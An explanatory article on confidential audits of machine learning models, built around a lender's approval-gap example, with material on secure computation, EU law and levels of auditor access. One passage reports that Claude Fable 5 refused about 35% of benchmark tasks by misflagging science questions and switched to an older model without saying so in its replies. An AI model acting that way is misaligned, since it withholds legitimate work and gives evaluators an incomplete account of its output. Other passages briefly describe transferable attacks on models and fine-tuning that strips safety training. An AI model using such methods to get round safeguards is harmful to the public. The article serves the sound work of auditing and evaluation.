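# Auditing machine learning models when developer and auditor trust each other but cannot share their data and algorithms

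## The problem: a willing developer, an honest auditor, and secrets on both sides

An audit of a machine learning model checks whether the model behaves as it should, and is usually done by someone outside the organisation that built it. Banks, employers, hospitals and governments use such models to make decisions about people, most of whom cannot examine the model themselves. The developer, meaning the organisation that owns the model and controls access to it, may be willing to let an auditor look. But the developer must keep its model and data confidential, and the auditor's tests are often confidential too, so the two often cannot show each other what the audit requires. They can still carry out the audit using techniques that range from a locked room and a confidentiality agreement to cryptographic calculation on data that nobody involved can read.

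### Models, weights, test sets and audits

A model is a computer program that turns an input into an output, such as a prediction or a piece of text. In machine learning, a training procedure finds the rule that connects the two, instead of a person writing it. The procedure adjusts numbers in the program, called weights, step by step until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. The *Glossary* of NTIA, a US government agency, defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to inputs. A very simple credit model might multiply an applicant's income, debts and years of work each by a weight, add up the results, and approve the loan if the total passes a threshold. A large language model runs far longer chains of arithmetic with billions of weights. In both cases the weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies that file has the model.

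The EU's AI Act, whose definitions are reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, distinguishes training data, which a developer uses to fit a model's learnable parameters, from testing data, which are used to evaluate the system independently before it goes on the market. A test set is a collection of testing data, made up of inputs the model has not seen before, often with the right answers attached. If the test questions slip into the training data, the model can score well simply because it has seen them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem data contamination.

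In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with relevant standards, policies or procedures. They divide the work into verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or of the company behind it. They want audits of the leading AI companies to cover the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and its decision-making. But the basic unit of an audit is one claim about how one model behaves, such as that a chatbot refuses to help with weapons or that a lender's software treats two groups of applicants alike.

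A customer, regulator, investor or insurer then relies on the answer, and has two reasons to want more than the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues describe commercial pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early, and groupthink, in which members of a close-knit team keep their doubts to themselves. Groupthink can affect even an honest developer. *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, from OpenMined, which builds software for working with private data, says that outside audits validate what insiders claim and cover questions that insiders missed.

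### A lender and 1,000 applicants

Suppose a lender uses a secret credit model to decide on loans. An auditor holds the confidential records of 1,000 applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B, and wants to know whether the model approves the two groups at similar rates. Someone outside the lender could realistically hold such records. OpenMined describes a fairness check that depends on demographic information about a company's users that only a third party holds.

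The auditor wants one number. If the model approves *a* applicants from group A and *b* from group B, then

gap = | *a*/500 − *b*/500 |

With 300 approvals in group A and 250 in group B, the rates are 60% and 50% and the gap is 10 percentage points. (If the records are a random sample, the standard error on that gap is about three points, and no technique for keeping secrets will make it smaller.)

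Anyone who has the 1,000 decisions can do this sum in seconds, but getting the decisions is hard. The lender could send its model to the auditor, but that would reveal the weights. If the auditor sends its records to the lender instead, the lender sees the finances of 1,000 people and learns exactly which cases will determine the audit's result. An online interface to the model does not help much, because the lender still receives every record and the auditor receives 1,000 individual decisions when it wanted a single figure.

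### Three kinds of trust

Now suppose that the lender and the auditor have worked together for years, and neither expects the other to lie. That may not be enough for them to swap files, because "trust" covers three different beliefs here, and the first doesn't guarantee the other two. Trust in honesty is the belief that the lender will run its real model and the auditor will report the real gap. Trust in safekeeping is the belief that the other side can protect a secret from thieves and from its own mistakes. Credibility with outsiders means that people who took no part in the audit will believe its result.

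A secret can leak even when every organization that holds it acts in good faith, and each shared copy adds another place it can leak from. Lindell and Pinkas (2009) give the example of intelligence agencies that must work together but cannot open their files to one another, because a single mole in one agency would then have access to an overwhelming number of sources.

AI companies faced the same problem in 2026. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, a data supplier worth $10 billion, after attackers breached the company through a poisoned version of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the breach put the training methods behind leading language models at risk and prompted investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor was a partner with legitimate access to sensitive material,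 and its good intentions did not prevent the breach.

Broader figures suggest that this was not an isolated event. Verizon's latest annual study of data breaches (Verizon, 2026) draws on data from 2025. According to eSecurity Planet's summary, *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), the study found that third parties were involved in 48% of breaches and that people's actions contributed to 62%. These are shares of breaches, so they do not measure how likely a particular auditor is to leak, but they make it hard to assume that a trusted partner's computers are safe. A confidentiality agreement changes little, because it obliges the auditor to keep the secrets without making its computers more secure.

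The auditor may have excellent private reasons to believe the lender, but a regulator who reads "the gap is 10 points" does not share them. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the two lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides, and can find errors but is less likely to find deliberate deception. The two higher levels aim to deal with deception as well, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged them not yet feasible. An audit that assumes the developer is honest belongs with the lower levels, however good the relationship, unless it also produces evidence that a sceptical outsider can check.

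### Duties to people outside the audit

Even if the lender and the auditor trusted each other completely, neither would have the right to disclose everything it holds. The lender has duties to its borrowers, and it may have bought credit histories under a licence that forbids passing them on. The auditor has duties to the 1,000 applicants. Neither can waive these duties on behalf of the people concerned.

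Such legal duties can keep even willing partners from sharing data, as in an Estonian case described by Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek (2018) in *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*. By 2012, nearly 43% of the IT students who had enrolled in the previous five years had failed to graduate. An industry association wanted to know whether companies were luring them away with jobs, which meant linking education records to tax records. The Ministry of Education and the Tax Board served the same state, but privacy law barred them from pooling the data. The law did allow them to share records in which each student could not be told apart from a group of similar students, but many students had too few similar peers, which would have weakened the analysis. The researchers instead used secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute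 a joint result without showing each other their inputs. They found no correlation between working while studying and failing to graduate on time.

State secrecy can have the same effect. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier, a model that flags worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. The agency had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they could not test the classifier together on real conversations. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts and ran the classifier on them, and the agency checked the scores against the expected labels. In this test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms. On real traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, which Anthropic cleared with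 a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together.

Invented data thus let both partners meet their obligations, but it made the test cleaner than reality. This drawback would be more serious for the lender, because the approval gap among 1,000 invented applicants depends on how someone invented them and is weak evidence of the gap among real ones.

### Honest-but-curious parties and cheating parties

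Cryptographers call a party "honest-but-curious", or "semi-honest", if it follows the agreed procedure exactly but may study everything the procedure shows it, so secrets must still be hidden from it. A "malicious" party may do anything, including supplying false data.

An honest-but-curious lender would run its real model on every record but keep a copy of the records. An honest-but-curious auditor would submit the real records but search the 1,000 decisions for clues to the model's weights. A cheating lender might swap in a fairer model for the audit, and a cheating auditor might submit artificial records designed to expose the weights.

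Assuming that each side is "curious" is right even for two organisations on good terms, though the word may sound to them like an accusation, because the assumption also covers theft. Evans and colleagues mention participants whom the others trust to act honestly, but who cannot fully guarantee that nobody will break into their storage later. A thief who copies the auditor's disks after the audit gets whatever the auditor had, so the secret is safest if the auditor never received it. The assumption does not cover an intruder who alters the software while the audit is running, because that makes an honest organisation behave like a cheating one.

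Evans and colleagues define a party's *view* as its input, its random choices, and all the messages it receives. A procedure is secure against honest-but-curious parties if an algorithm, called a *simulator*, could use only a party's input and final output to produce a view that nobody can distinguish from the real one. If the auditor could have made up convincing messages from its own records and the gap alone, it learned nothing more about the model from the real ones.

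This definition compares a real procedure with an ideal one, in which the lender and the auditor both give their secrets to a perfectly trustworthy third party, who computes the gap, announces it and reveals nothing else. The real procedure is secure if it reveals no more than the third party would. Such third parties are scarce in practice. OpenMined points out that an organisation with enough expertise to guard a bank's data properly probably works in banking, and so may have a conflict of interest. It would also be another target for data theft.

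The task is easier when the parties trust each other not to cheat, because they still need confidentiality but don't need proof of each other's honesty. *SoK* (2025), a survey of secure multi-party computation, describes how designers add such proof to a procedure that works for honest-but-curious parties. They use tools such as commitments, which fix a hidden value so that its owner cannot change it later, and zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. Every participant must then prove that it behaved as an honest one would. A lender and an auditor who trust each other's honesty can leave out these additions, unless a third party needs the proof.

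They should still guard against mistakes, because an honest lender can load last year's model by accident, and the auditor would then report a correct gap for the wrong model. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed public procedure computes from a file of any size. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to build a second file with the same hash or to recover a large secret file from its hash. The lender can compute one hash from the model under audit and another from the model used for real loan decisions, and the auditor can compare the two without seeing any weights. This comparison alone can detect accidental mismatches but not fraud, because a dishonest lender could hash one file and run another.

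### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, put the conflict between the two sides into set notation. Let M be the model owner and E the evaluator, here the lender and the auditor. Each knows certain things, I_M and I_E. Within what it knows, each has a private set, P_M or P_E, that it wants to keep from the other. Each also has a required set, R_M or R_E, of things it needs from the other for the audit to go ahead. A privacy problem exists if at least one of these overlaps contains something:

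- P_M ∩ R_E: the auditor needs something that the lender wants to keep private.
- P_E ∩ R_M: the lender needs something that the auditor wants to keep private.

If both overlaps contain something, the problem is mutual. Take the version of the audit in which the lender runs its model behind an online interface:

| Set | Contents in the lender example |
|---|---|
| P_M, private to the lender | the weights, and individual decisions that could help someone reconstruct them |
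| R_E, required by the auditor | the model's decisions on the 1,000 records |
| P_E, private to the auditor | the 1,000 records |
| R_M, required by the lender | the 1,000 records, as inputs for the model |

The individual decisions lie in the first overlap and the records in the second, so the problem is mutual.

If the lender sends its model to the auditor, it no longer needs the records, but it will want assurance that the auditor keeps the weights secure, and Bucknall and colleagues count assurances as information too. To get that assurance, the lender may ask to watch the auditor at work, and so may see the test after all. Trusting the auditor's honesty removes one reason to watch, the fear that the auditor will break the agreed rules, but the lender will still worry that someone else could steal the weights.

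The auditor faces the same problem. Bucknall and colleagues note that when a developer runs the model and promises not to log the auditor's questions, the auditor has no clear way to verify the promise. An auditor that trusts the developer will believe it, but the developer could still log the questions by accident if someone forgets to switch off a logging system.

One objection is that a willing developer should see the tests because it could then help. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who realised, on reading the final report of an outside audit, that they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known more about the approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer can instead give the auditor more access and more information about the model. They accept that the auditor may then waste some effort rediscovering what the developer already knew, but think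 independence may be worth it. The objection is weak in the lender's case, because the auditor mainly needs to know what format the model expects, and a few made-up records are enough to show that.

The private sets are hard to shrink because duties to borrowers and applicants protect much of what is in them. The required sets are easier to shrink. The auditor asked for 1,000 decisions only to work out the gap, which the lender is willing to disclose. If a procedure can reveal the gap and nothing else, the auditor no longer needs the decisions, the lender no longer needs to read the records, and both overlaps are empty.

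## What each side keeps secret, and why

Bucknall and colleagues list what each side may want to protect, but caution that not every item matters in every audit. A lender with a simple credit model has little to hide apart from the model's weights and its borrowers' records, while a company that sells access to a large language model has much more. The auditor who tests that language model may also want to protect test questions that took years to write.

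### The developer's secrets

The developer's most important secret is the model's weights. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and someone who stole the weights would avoid that cost. The developer would bear the loss. If the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, theft would also put the public at risk, because the thief could run the copy without the developer's safeguards. An auditor without the weights can still test how the model behaves, but can't examine the calculations that cause that behaviour. Searching for inputs that make the model misbehave is also slower, because the faster automated methods use the model's internals.

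Architecture, training methods and sampling procedures are know-how. Architecture is the model's internal layout, such as the number, size and type of its layers. A sampling procedure is how the developer runs the finished model to get an answer, for instance by generating several attempts and picking one. Disclosing this know-how would mainly harm the developer, because rivals could copy it. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, partly through better architectures. OpenAI left the architecture out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing "the competitive landscape".

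Without this know-how, an auditor can find a fault but may not be able to explain it. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model and the trained model in *Auditing AI*. They think the training procedure is the most likely of these to expose trade secrets, but that it can also help an auditor diagnose bad behaviour and point out problems the designers overlooked. An auditor who only wants to measure the lender's approval gap doesn't need the training procedure.

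Training data is harder to share because disclosure can hurt many people. The data may include private messages, material licensed from others, expensive human ratings of the model's answers, or copyrighted works. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer may hide its data to defend against copyright claims.

An auditor who can't see the training data can't tell whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or memorized it. In 2023, researchers showcased GPT-4's ability to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this is less impressive if the training data contained many such drawings, and an online thread does collect TikZ animals. A tool that only reports whether a given item is in the data would help with a copyright check, but not with a broad search for harmful material. The data matters less for a fairness audit. As Cen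 and colleagues explain, the same training data can produce a hiring model that discriminates and one that doesn't, so the auditor has to test the model itself.

Developers may also be vague about which version of a model they are running, since an exact description could reveal its architecture or later modifications. An auditor who doesn't know the version can't tell whether the result applies to the product customers use. Developers can easily solve this by giving each version an arbitrary serial number, which identifies it without describing it.

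Developers and auditors find it harder to agree on access to versions without safeguards, which most developers of commercial language models have but don't release. These versions answer harmful requests, so a leak could hurt the public. But an auditor needs one to find out the most a model can do, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it. Developers also hide how their safeguards work, since the details would help attackers get around them and competitors copy them. An auditor who has neither the details nor an unprotected version can't measure how much difference the safeguards make.

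User logs record what customers typed and what the model replied. Disclosing them would mostly harm the customers, who may have asked about an illness or a business plan. Without logs, the auditor has to guess how people use the model. For example, Anthropic tested its classifier for harmful nuclear conversations on artificial prompts, and the test did not reveal the false alarms that news from the Middle East later caused.

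### The auditor's secrets

Auditors keep test questions secret mainly to keep them out of training data, because a model trained on the questions would get a misleading score. This contamination can happen by accident, such as when an engineer adds old audit logs to the training set. Some questions are also dangerous to reveal. A thorough test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, for example, may contain information that would help an attacker.

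Auditors may also want to hide their methods and metrics so that nobody tunes the model to the test. Suppose the lender learns that the auditor will compare only approval rates. The lender could then approve one in five of the 250 rejected applicants from group B at random. That would add 50 approvals and reduce the gap from 10 percentage points to zero, without making the model any better at recognising which members of group B can repay a loan.

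Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal. Software in the company's cars used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to recognise an official emissions test, and weakened the emission controls at all other times. Volkswagen could hardly have written it without knowing the test in detail. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test, because it usually knows when an audit is taking place and controls the system throughout. An honest developer wouldn't cheat like this, but its engineers may still put most of their effort into improving a number they know the auditor will measure.

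The third thing the auditor keeps secret is other people's records, such as those of the 1,000 loan applicants. Disclosing these records would harm the applicants, and the lender loses little by not seeing them, apart from a chance to spot errors.

### ARC-AGI's semi-private test set

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests for AI systems. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests, can protect its questions when a competitor submits a program, because it controls where the program runs. It can't do this with a commercial model, because the weights stay with the developer and ARC Prize has to send its questions to the developer's interface.

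ARC Prize therefore keeps a separate set of "semi-private" tasks for commercial models. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the second version of the test has 120 semi-private tasks and another 120 fully private ones for final scoring in its competition. Bucknall and colleagues say that OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the semi-private tasks because of the risk of logging.

ARC Prize requires every developer it tests to agree not to retain the questions, and it tries to build personal relationships with the researchers. It accepts that some questions may still leak over time. It releases a new version of the test about once a year, and it compares scores on the semi-private questions with scores on the public ones, which anyone can train on. If the difference shrinks, the semi-private questions may have leaked. This check is rough because, with 120 questions, the standard error on a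 score of 50% is between four and five percentage points, so a small leak would be hard to detect.

The arrangement broke down in 2026 over the 30-day data retention policy for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, described in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests under that policy but said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Neither side had to suspect the other of cheating, because the retained questions could leak during those 30 days.

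### Which secrets the two sides can agree to share

Developers and auditors keep most of their secrets for proprietary, privacy or security reasons. Proprietary reasons are commercial, and include protecting trade secrets and avoiding copyright claims. Privacy reasons come from the data protection law, consent terms and contracts that protect the people whose data a developer or auditor holds. Security reasons are to prevent the theft of weights and the spread of hazardous knowledge. The auditor's fear of contamination doesn't quite fit any of these categories, because it is a reason to protect the accuracy of future tests.

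What matters for a willing developer and a willing auditor is whether the secret is theirs to share:

| Secret | Main reason | Whose agreement is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, training methods, sampling procedures, weights of an ordinary model | Proprietary | The developer's |
| Weights of a dangerous model, versions without safeguards, details of safeguards | Security and proprietary | The developer's, though outsiders share the risk |
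| Licensed training data | Proprietary (contract) | The licensor's |
| User logs, applicants' records, personal data in training sets | Privacy | Each person's, unless the law provides another basis |
| Ordinary test questions and metrics | Accuracy of future tests | The auditor's |
| Classified test questions | Security | The government's |

Trust helps most in the first row, where the developer can accept a risk to its own business. It helps somewhat with ordinary test questions, but the auditor can't take them back if they leak from the developer's systems. It doesn't help with applicants' records or classified questions. Copyright exposure is an awkward case because a developer can choose to show an auditor its training data, but a court could order even a loyal auditor to produce its notes.

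### The law in late 2026

Trade secret law leaves the most room for agreement. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer can therefore show its weights to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and keep its legal protection. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a similar arrangement in court, the "confidentiality ring", in which only certain named people may see sensitive evidence, and notes that the EU's Court of Justice accepted its use in the *RegioJet* case.

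Under *Article 78* of the EU AI Act, everyone involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. If a lender voluntarily hires an auditor, the auditor is probably not applying the Act, so its confidentiality duties would come mainly from its contract.

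The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and appoint outside experts for the work. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, allows the Commission to ask for source code, weights and any level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the Commission does, so EU law now recognises that the tester may have secrets too. The outside experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols.

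Private auditors have no such powers. They work under voluntary agreements and have little bargaining power, Bucknall and colleagues observe, because a developer that dislikes their terms can walk away. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can choose to sign, partly corrects this. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified outside evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort. Signatories must give the evaluators adequate access, which can include a model's internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality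 rules.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the EU AI Act in July 2026. It left the confidentiality rules in Article 78 and the Commission's evaluation powers in Article 92 unchanged. It allows the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, to order access to the AI systems the Office supervises and to appoint independent auditors. It also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, which now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027.

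The law limits willing partners most when the data is personal. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an organisation needs a legal basis to pass on personal records. Consent from the people in the records is one possible basis, but a contract between the lender and the auditor can't replace that consent. The organisation may reuse the records only for purposes compatible with the original one, and may share no more than the purpose requires.

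A stricter rule covers especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Article 4a, which the July amendments added to the AI Act, lets developers and users of AI systems process such data to detect and correct bias if synthetic or anonymised data would not work. (An earlier version covered only developers of high-risk systems.) Both must use state-of-the-art security and privacy-preserving measures and delete the data afterwards. They must also ensure it is "not transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties".

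Suppose groups A and B are ethnic groups and the lender, not the auditor, holds the applicants' ethnic data under Article 4a. The lender then can't send the records to the auditor, however much the two trust each other. If the auditor holds the records, as in the original example, it needs its own legal basis. Article 4a has no explicit rule on calculations that give the other party only the approval gap. Such a calculation looks much easier to defend than handing over the records, but a cautious lender would want legal advice first.

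### Should auditors have secrets at all?

If an auditor keeps its test secret, the public has to take the result on trust, which an outside audit is supposed to avoid. Bucknall and colleagues find this objection compelling, but reply that an audit can be partly secret. An accreditation body could inspect auditors and approve the good ones, and auditors could publish more about tests in less sensitive areas.

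ARC Prize publishes its testing software, its scoring rules and the models' outputs on public tasks, but keeps its other tasks and their answers secret. Three academics review its methods and data security, though not every result. Outsiders can therefore find mistakes in the procedure but not a wrong answer in the secret answer key. An auditor could partly fix this by publishing a hash of the test before the audit and the test itself after retiring it. Anyone could then check the questions and confirm that they hadn't been changed. This wouldn't work for hazardous questions or people's records, which have to stay secret.

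Whether the metric should be public depends on how easily a developer could improve the score without improving the model. ARC Prize can publish its scoring rules because a model still has to solve unfamiliar puzzles. The lender's approval gap is much easier to manipulate, as the random approvals showed. But hiding the metric does little to prevent this, since anyone can guess that a fairness audit will compare approval rates. Adding a second measurement, such as how often approved applicants from each group repay their loans, would work better.

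The other objection, which Anthropic's staff raised after an outside audit, is that developers could help more if they saw the auditor's method. The tests of Claude Fable 5 show what an auditor can miss without the developer's knowledge of the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused about 35% of the tasks on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. It flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. A separate log entry recorded the switch, but the response did not. An evaluator who read only the responses would have graded a mixture of two models as if it were one. These evaluators noticed the switch and separately reported the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone.

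This is good evidence that auditors need the developer's help, but not that the developer needs to see the questions. Anthropic could explain to any evaluator how the switch works and where the log records it, without knowing the evaluator's questions. Some problems do depend on the questions, such as a badly worded prompt that makes a capable model look weak. The auditor can test its format with the developer on a few spare questions, and discuss the method in more detail once it has recorded the results.

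## The audit tools that exist, and how much access each one needs

How much access a developer must give an auditor depends on the tool the auditor plans to use. An auditor needs two totals to measure the lender's approval gap, but may need to retrain a chatbot and examine its answers to find out whether it could help someone build a weapon.

### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish five kinds of access:

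- Black-box access lets the auditor choose inputs and see the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability a language model assigns to each possible next word.
- White-box access covers everything inside the model: the weights, the activations (intermediate numbers that the model computes between input and output) and the gradients, which measure how much an output would change if someone slightly changed an input or a weight. The auditor can also train the model further.
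- De facto white-box access lets the auditor run all of these operations but not copy the weights.
- Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

De facto white-box access lets an auditor compute with a model's weights without being able to copy them, which suits a developer that trusts its auditor but worries about theft. Casper and colleagues list the techniques that each level of access permits, and only copying the weights requires full white-box access, so an auditor can run every test on the list without a copy.

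### Eight families of tools

| Family | What goes in | What comes out | Least access that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test suites | Fixed inputs and a scoring rule | A score | Black-box |
| Fairness metrics | Decisions sorted by group, sometimes with true outcomes | A difference between groups | Totals for each group |
| Searches for failures | A description of the failure and some starting inputs | Inputs that cause it | Black-box, though gradients help greatly |
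| Explanation methods | One decision and the input behind it | The inputs that mattered most | Black-box, though often unreliable |
| Inspection of internals | Activations for chosen inputs | Evidence of what the model represents | De facto white-box |
| Fine-tuning tests | A small set of new training examples | Behaviour after further training | De facto white-box |
| Training-data inspection | The dataset, or a tool that searches it | Harmful, copyrighted or leaked items | Outside-the-box |
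| Document review | Design records, code, internal test results | Weak points in the process, and ideas for tests | Outside-the-box |

A behavioural test suite for a chatbot might consist of 500 harmful requests and a rule for deciding whether each reply counts as a refusal. The suite is easy to repeat and its results are easy to compare across models, but it covers only the situations its designers thought of.

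Fairness metrics need even less access. The lender's approval gap is a version of the statistical parity difference, which compares how often each group gets a favourable decision. Another common metric, the average odds difference, also uses the true outcomes:

average odds difference = ½ × [(FPR_B − FPR_A) + (TPR_B − TPR_A)]

Here TPR is the share of good borrowers the model approves, and FPR is the share of bad borrowers it approves. The lender can't easily supply these figures, because it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

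To search for failures, an auditor looks for unusual inputs that make a model misbehave. With black-box access, the auditor tries an input, looks at the result, changes the input and tries again. With gradients, a program can calculate which change will move the output furthest in the wrong direction. Casper and colleagues note that researchers develop many black-box attacks as white-box attacks on an open model, whose weights they have, and then try them on a closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

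Gradients can also reveal the model they are computed from. In a simple credit model that multiplies income by a weight, the gradient of the score with respect to income is that weight. A lender that showed an auditor the gradients would reveal the model, so a developer has to consider what each tool returns to the auditor as well as what it uses.

Explanation methods are meant to show why a model made a particular decision. With a black-box method, an auditor might raise a rejected applicant's income slightly and check whether the model then approves the application. Casper and colleagues warn that black-box methods often fail to identify what caused a decision, and that language models' explanations of their own answers tend not to match their real reasoning. With white-box methods, an auditor can also use gradients and relate a decision to concepts inside the model.

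Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear. Black-box tests can produce examples for and against this. An auditor who can inspect the internals can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations which kind of user is speaking. If the probe fails, Casper and colleagues argue, this is stronger evidence than black-box tests provide that the chatbot won't pander. But a poor probe may miss information that the chatbot uses, and they acknowledge that methods for reading internals are still imperfect.

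Auditors can use fine-tuning to look for abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. The auditor supplies a small set of examples, the developer trains the model on them, and the auditor tests the result. Casper and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. The auditor doesn't need to see the weights, because the developer can offer fine-tuning as a service, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5 customers.

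The last two families, inspecting training data and reading documents, don't involve running the model. Researchers searching through popular training datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that the datasets' users had overlooked. Documents can show an auditor where to look. For example, if the people who rated a chatbot's answers all came from one country, the auditor knows which biases to test for. Documents also save time, since finding the right settings for a fine-tuning test can take weeks or months and the developer usually has them already.

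### A survey of 390 tools

Auditors have plenty of tools for some of this work and very few for the rest. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, collected 390 tools between August 2022 and September 2023 from academic papers, news articles, government reports and web searches. They also held 27 interviews with 35 people who audit AI systems or build audit tools, at 24 organisations including technology companies, newsrooms, universities and government agencies. They sorted the tools into seven stages of an audit:

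| Stage | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| Finding harms worth investigating | 43 |
| Setting and managing standards | 184 |
| Giving auditors controlled access to private models and data | 12 |
| Collecting data from outside the developer | 42 |
| Analysing performance | 116 |
| Communicating the results | 2 |
| Advocating for change | 13 |

(The counts add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several stages, and a summary table in the same paper has slightly higher figures.)

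"Tool" here covers documents as well as software. Of the 184 tools for standards, 75 are statements of principle and similar documents, and only 8% of the 184 include any code or data. The 116 performance tools include software, with 63 for accuracy and safety, 33 for explanation and 27 for fairness. Practitioners doubted some of these methods, and one said that changing a model's inputs at random can produce combinations that no real person would have.

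A willing developer and an honest auditor most need the 12 tools for controlled access. For-profit companies built three quarters of these tools. Only a quarter are open source, compared with 74% of the tools for collecting data from outside. Interviewees distrusted access that the audited company controls, and one auditor said that it usually goes to people "willing to say nice things". Interviewees also complained that companies left out details such as the model's version or how they had sampled the data, and often made auditors reveal in advance what they planned to test.

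Ojewale and colleagues recruited their interviewees through their own contacts and searched mainly in English, so we can learn little from their survey about auditing outside North America and Europe. Its counts also stop in 2023. The survey is still good evidence that tool builders had concentrated on measuring models and had given little attention to how an outsider gets access to a private model.

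### What 1,000 decisions can show

Suppose the auditor obtains the lender's 1,000 decisions, and the model approved 310 of the 500 applicants from group A and 260 of the 500 from group B. The approval rates are 0.62 and 0.52, so the gap is 0.10.

If the auditor had drawn a different 1,000 applicants from the same population, the gap would have come out slightly differently. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation:

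SE = √[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ]

= √[ 0.62 × 0.38/500 + 0.52 × 0.48/500 ] ≈ 0.031

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from roughly 0.04 to 0.16. Zero lies outside it, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the auditor can't say whether the true gap is nearer four points or sixteen, which could matter a great deal to a regulator.

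More records narrow the interval, though slowly, because the standard error only halves when the number of records quadruples. With the same approval rates and equal groups:

| Records | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| 4,000 | 0.016 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.09 to 0.11 |

The balance between the groups also affects precision. If 900 of the 1,000 applicants came from group A and 100 from group B, the standard error would rise to about 0.053 and the interval would include zero. The size of the smaller group limits what the auditor can conclude, and that group is often the one the audit is meant to protect. These figures mean little unless the records are a random sample of the lender's applicants, and adding more records of the same kind would not help.

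An auditor also can't tell from the gap alone what caused it. Suppose the model ignores group membership and approves 80% of applicants with high incomes and 30% of the others. If 320 of the 500 applicants in group A have high incomes, the model approves 256 of them and 54 of the rest, for a total of 310. If 220 of the 500 in group B have high incomes, it approves 176 of them and 84 of the rest, for a total of 260. The totals could also be 310 and 260 if the two groups had identical incomes but the model marked applicants down for living in postcodes where group B is common.

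The auditor could tell these cases apart by splitting each group by income, which gives four pairs of totals instead of two. This still requires no access to the weights, but the lender or the auditor must know the applicants' incomes. Judging whether the lender *should* rely so heavily on income is harder. The auditor would need repayment data and probably the records of how the lender designed the model.

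### When the auditor gets only part of the data

To protect people's privacy, a developer may hand over fewer records, remove some columns, add noise or supply artificial records. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, tested how much each restriction damages a fairness audit.

They used two public datasets, covering 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia and 221,702 people with low incomes in New York State. They trained one model to predict reoffending in Georgia and another to predict public health insurance coverage in New York, and set aside 30% of the records in each dataset for the audit. They measured the racial gap in each model's predictions on the audit records and calculated a 95% interval. Then they made the data worse, measured the gap again, and counted how many of the new estimates fell inside the original interval. They repeated this over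 100 random divisions of the data. Since both models had fairly small gaps, they also built versions with very large gaps by reassigning most of the people with positive predictions to the disadvantaged group.

These are the results when the auditor can see or obtain the model's predictions, with the range across the two datasets and the small and large gaps:

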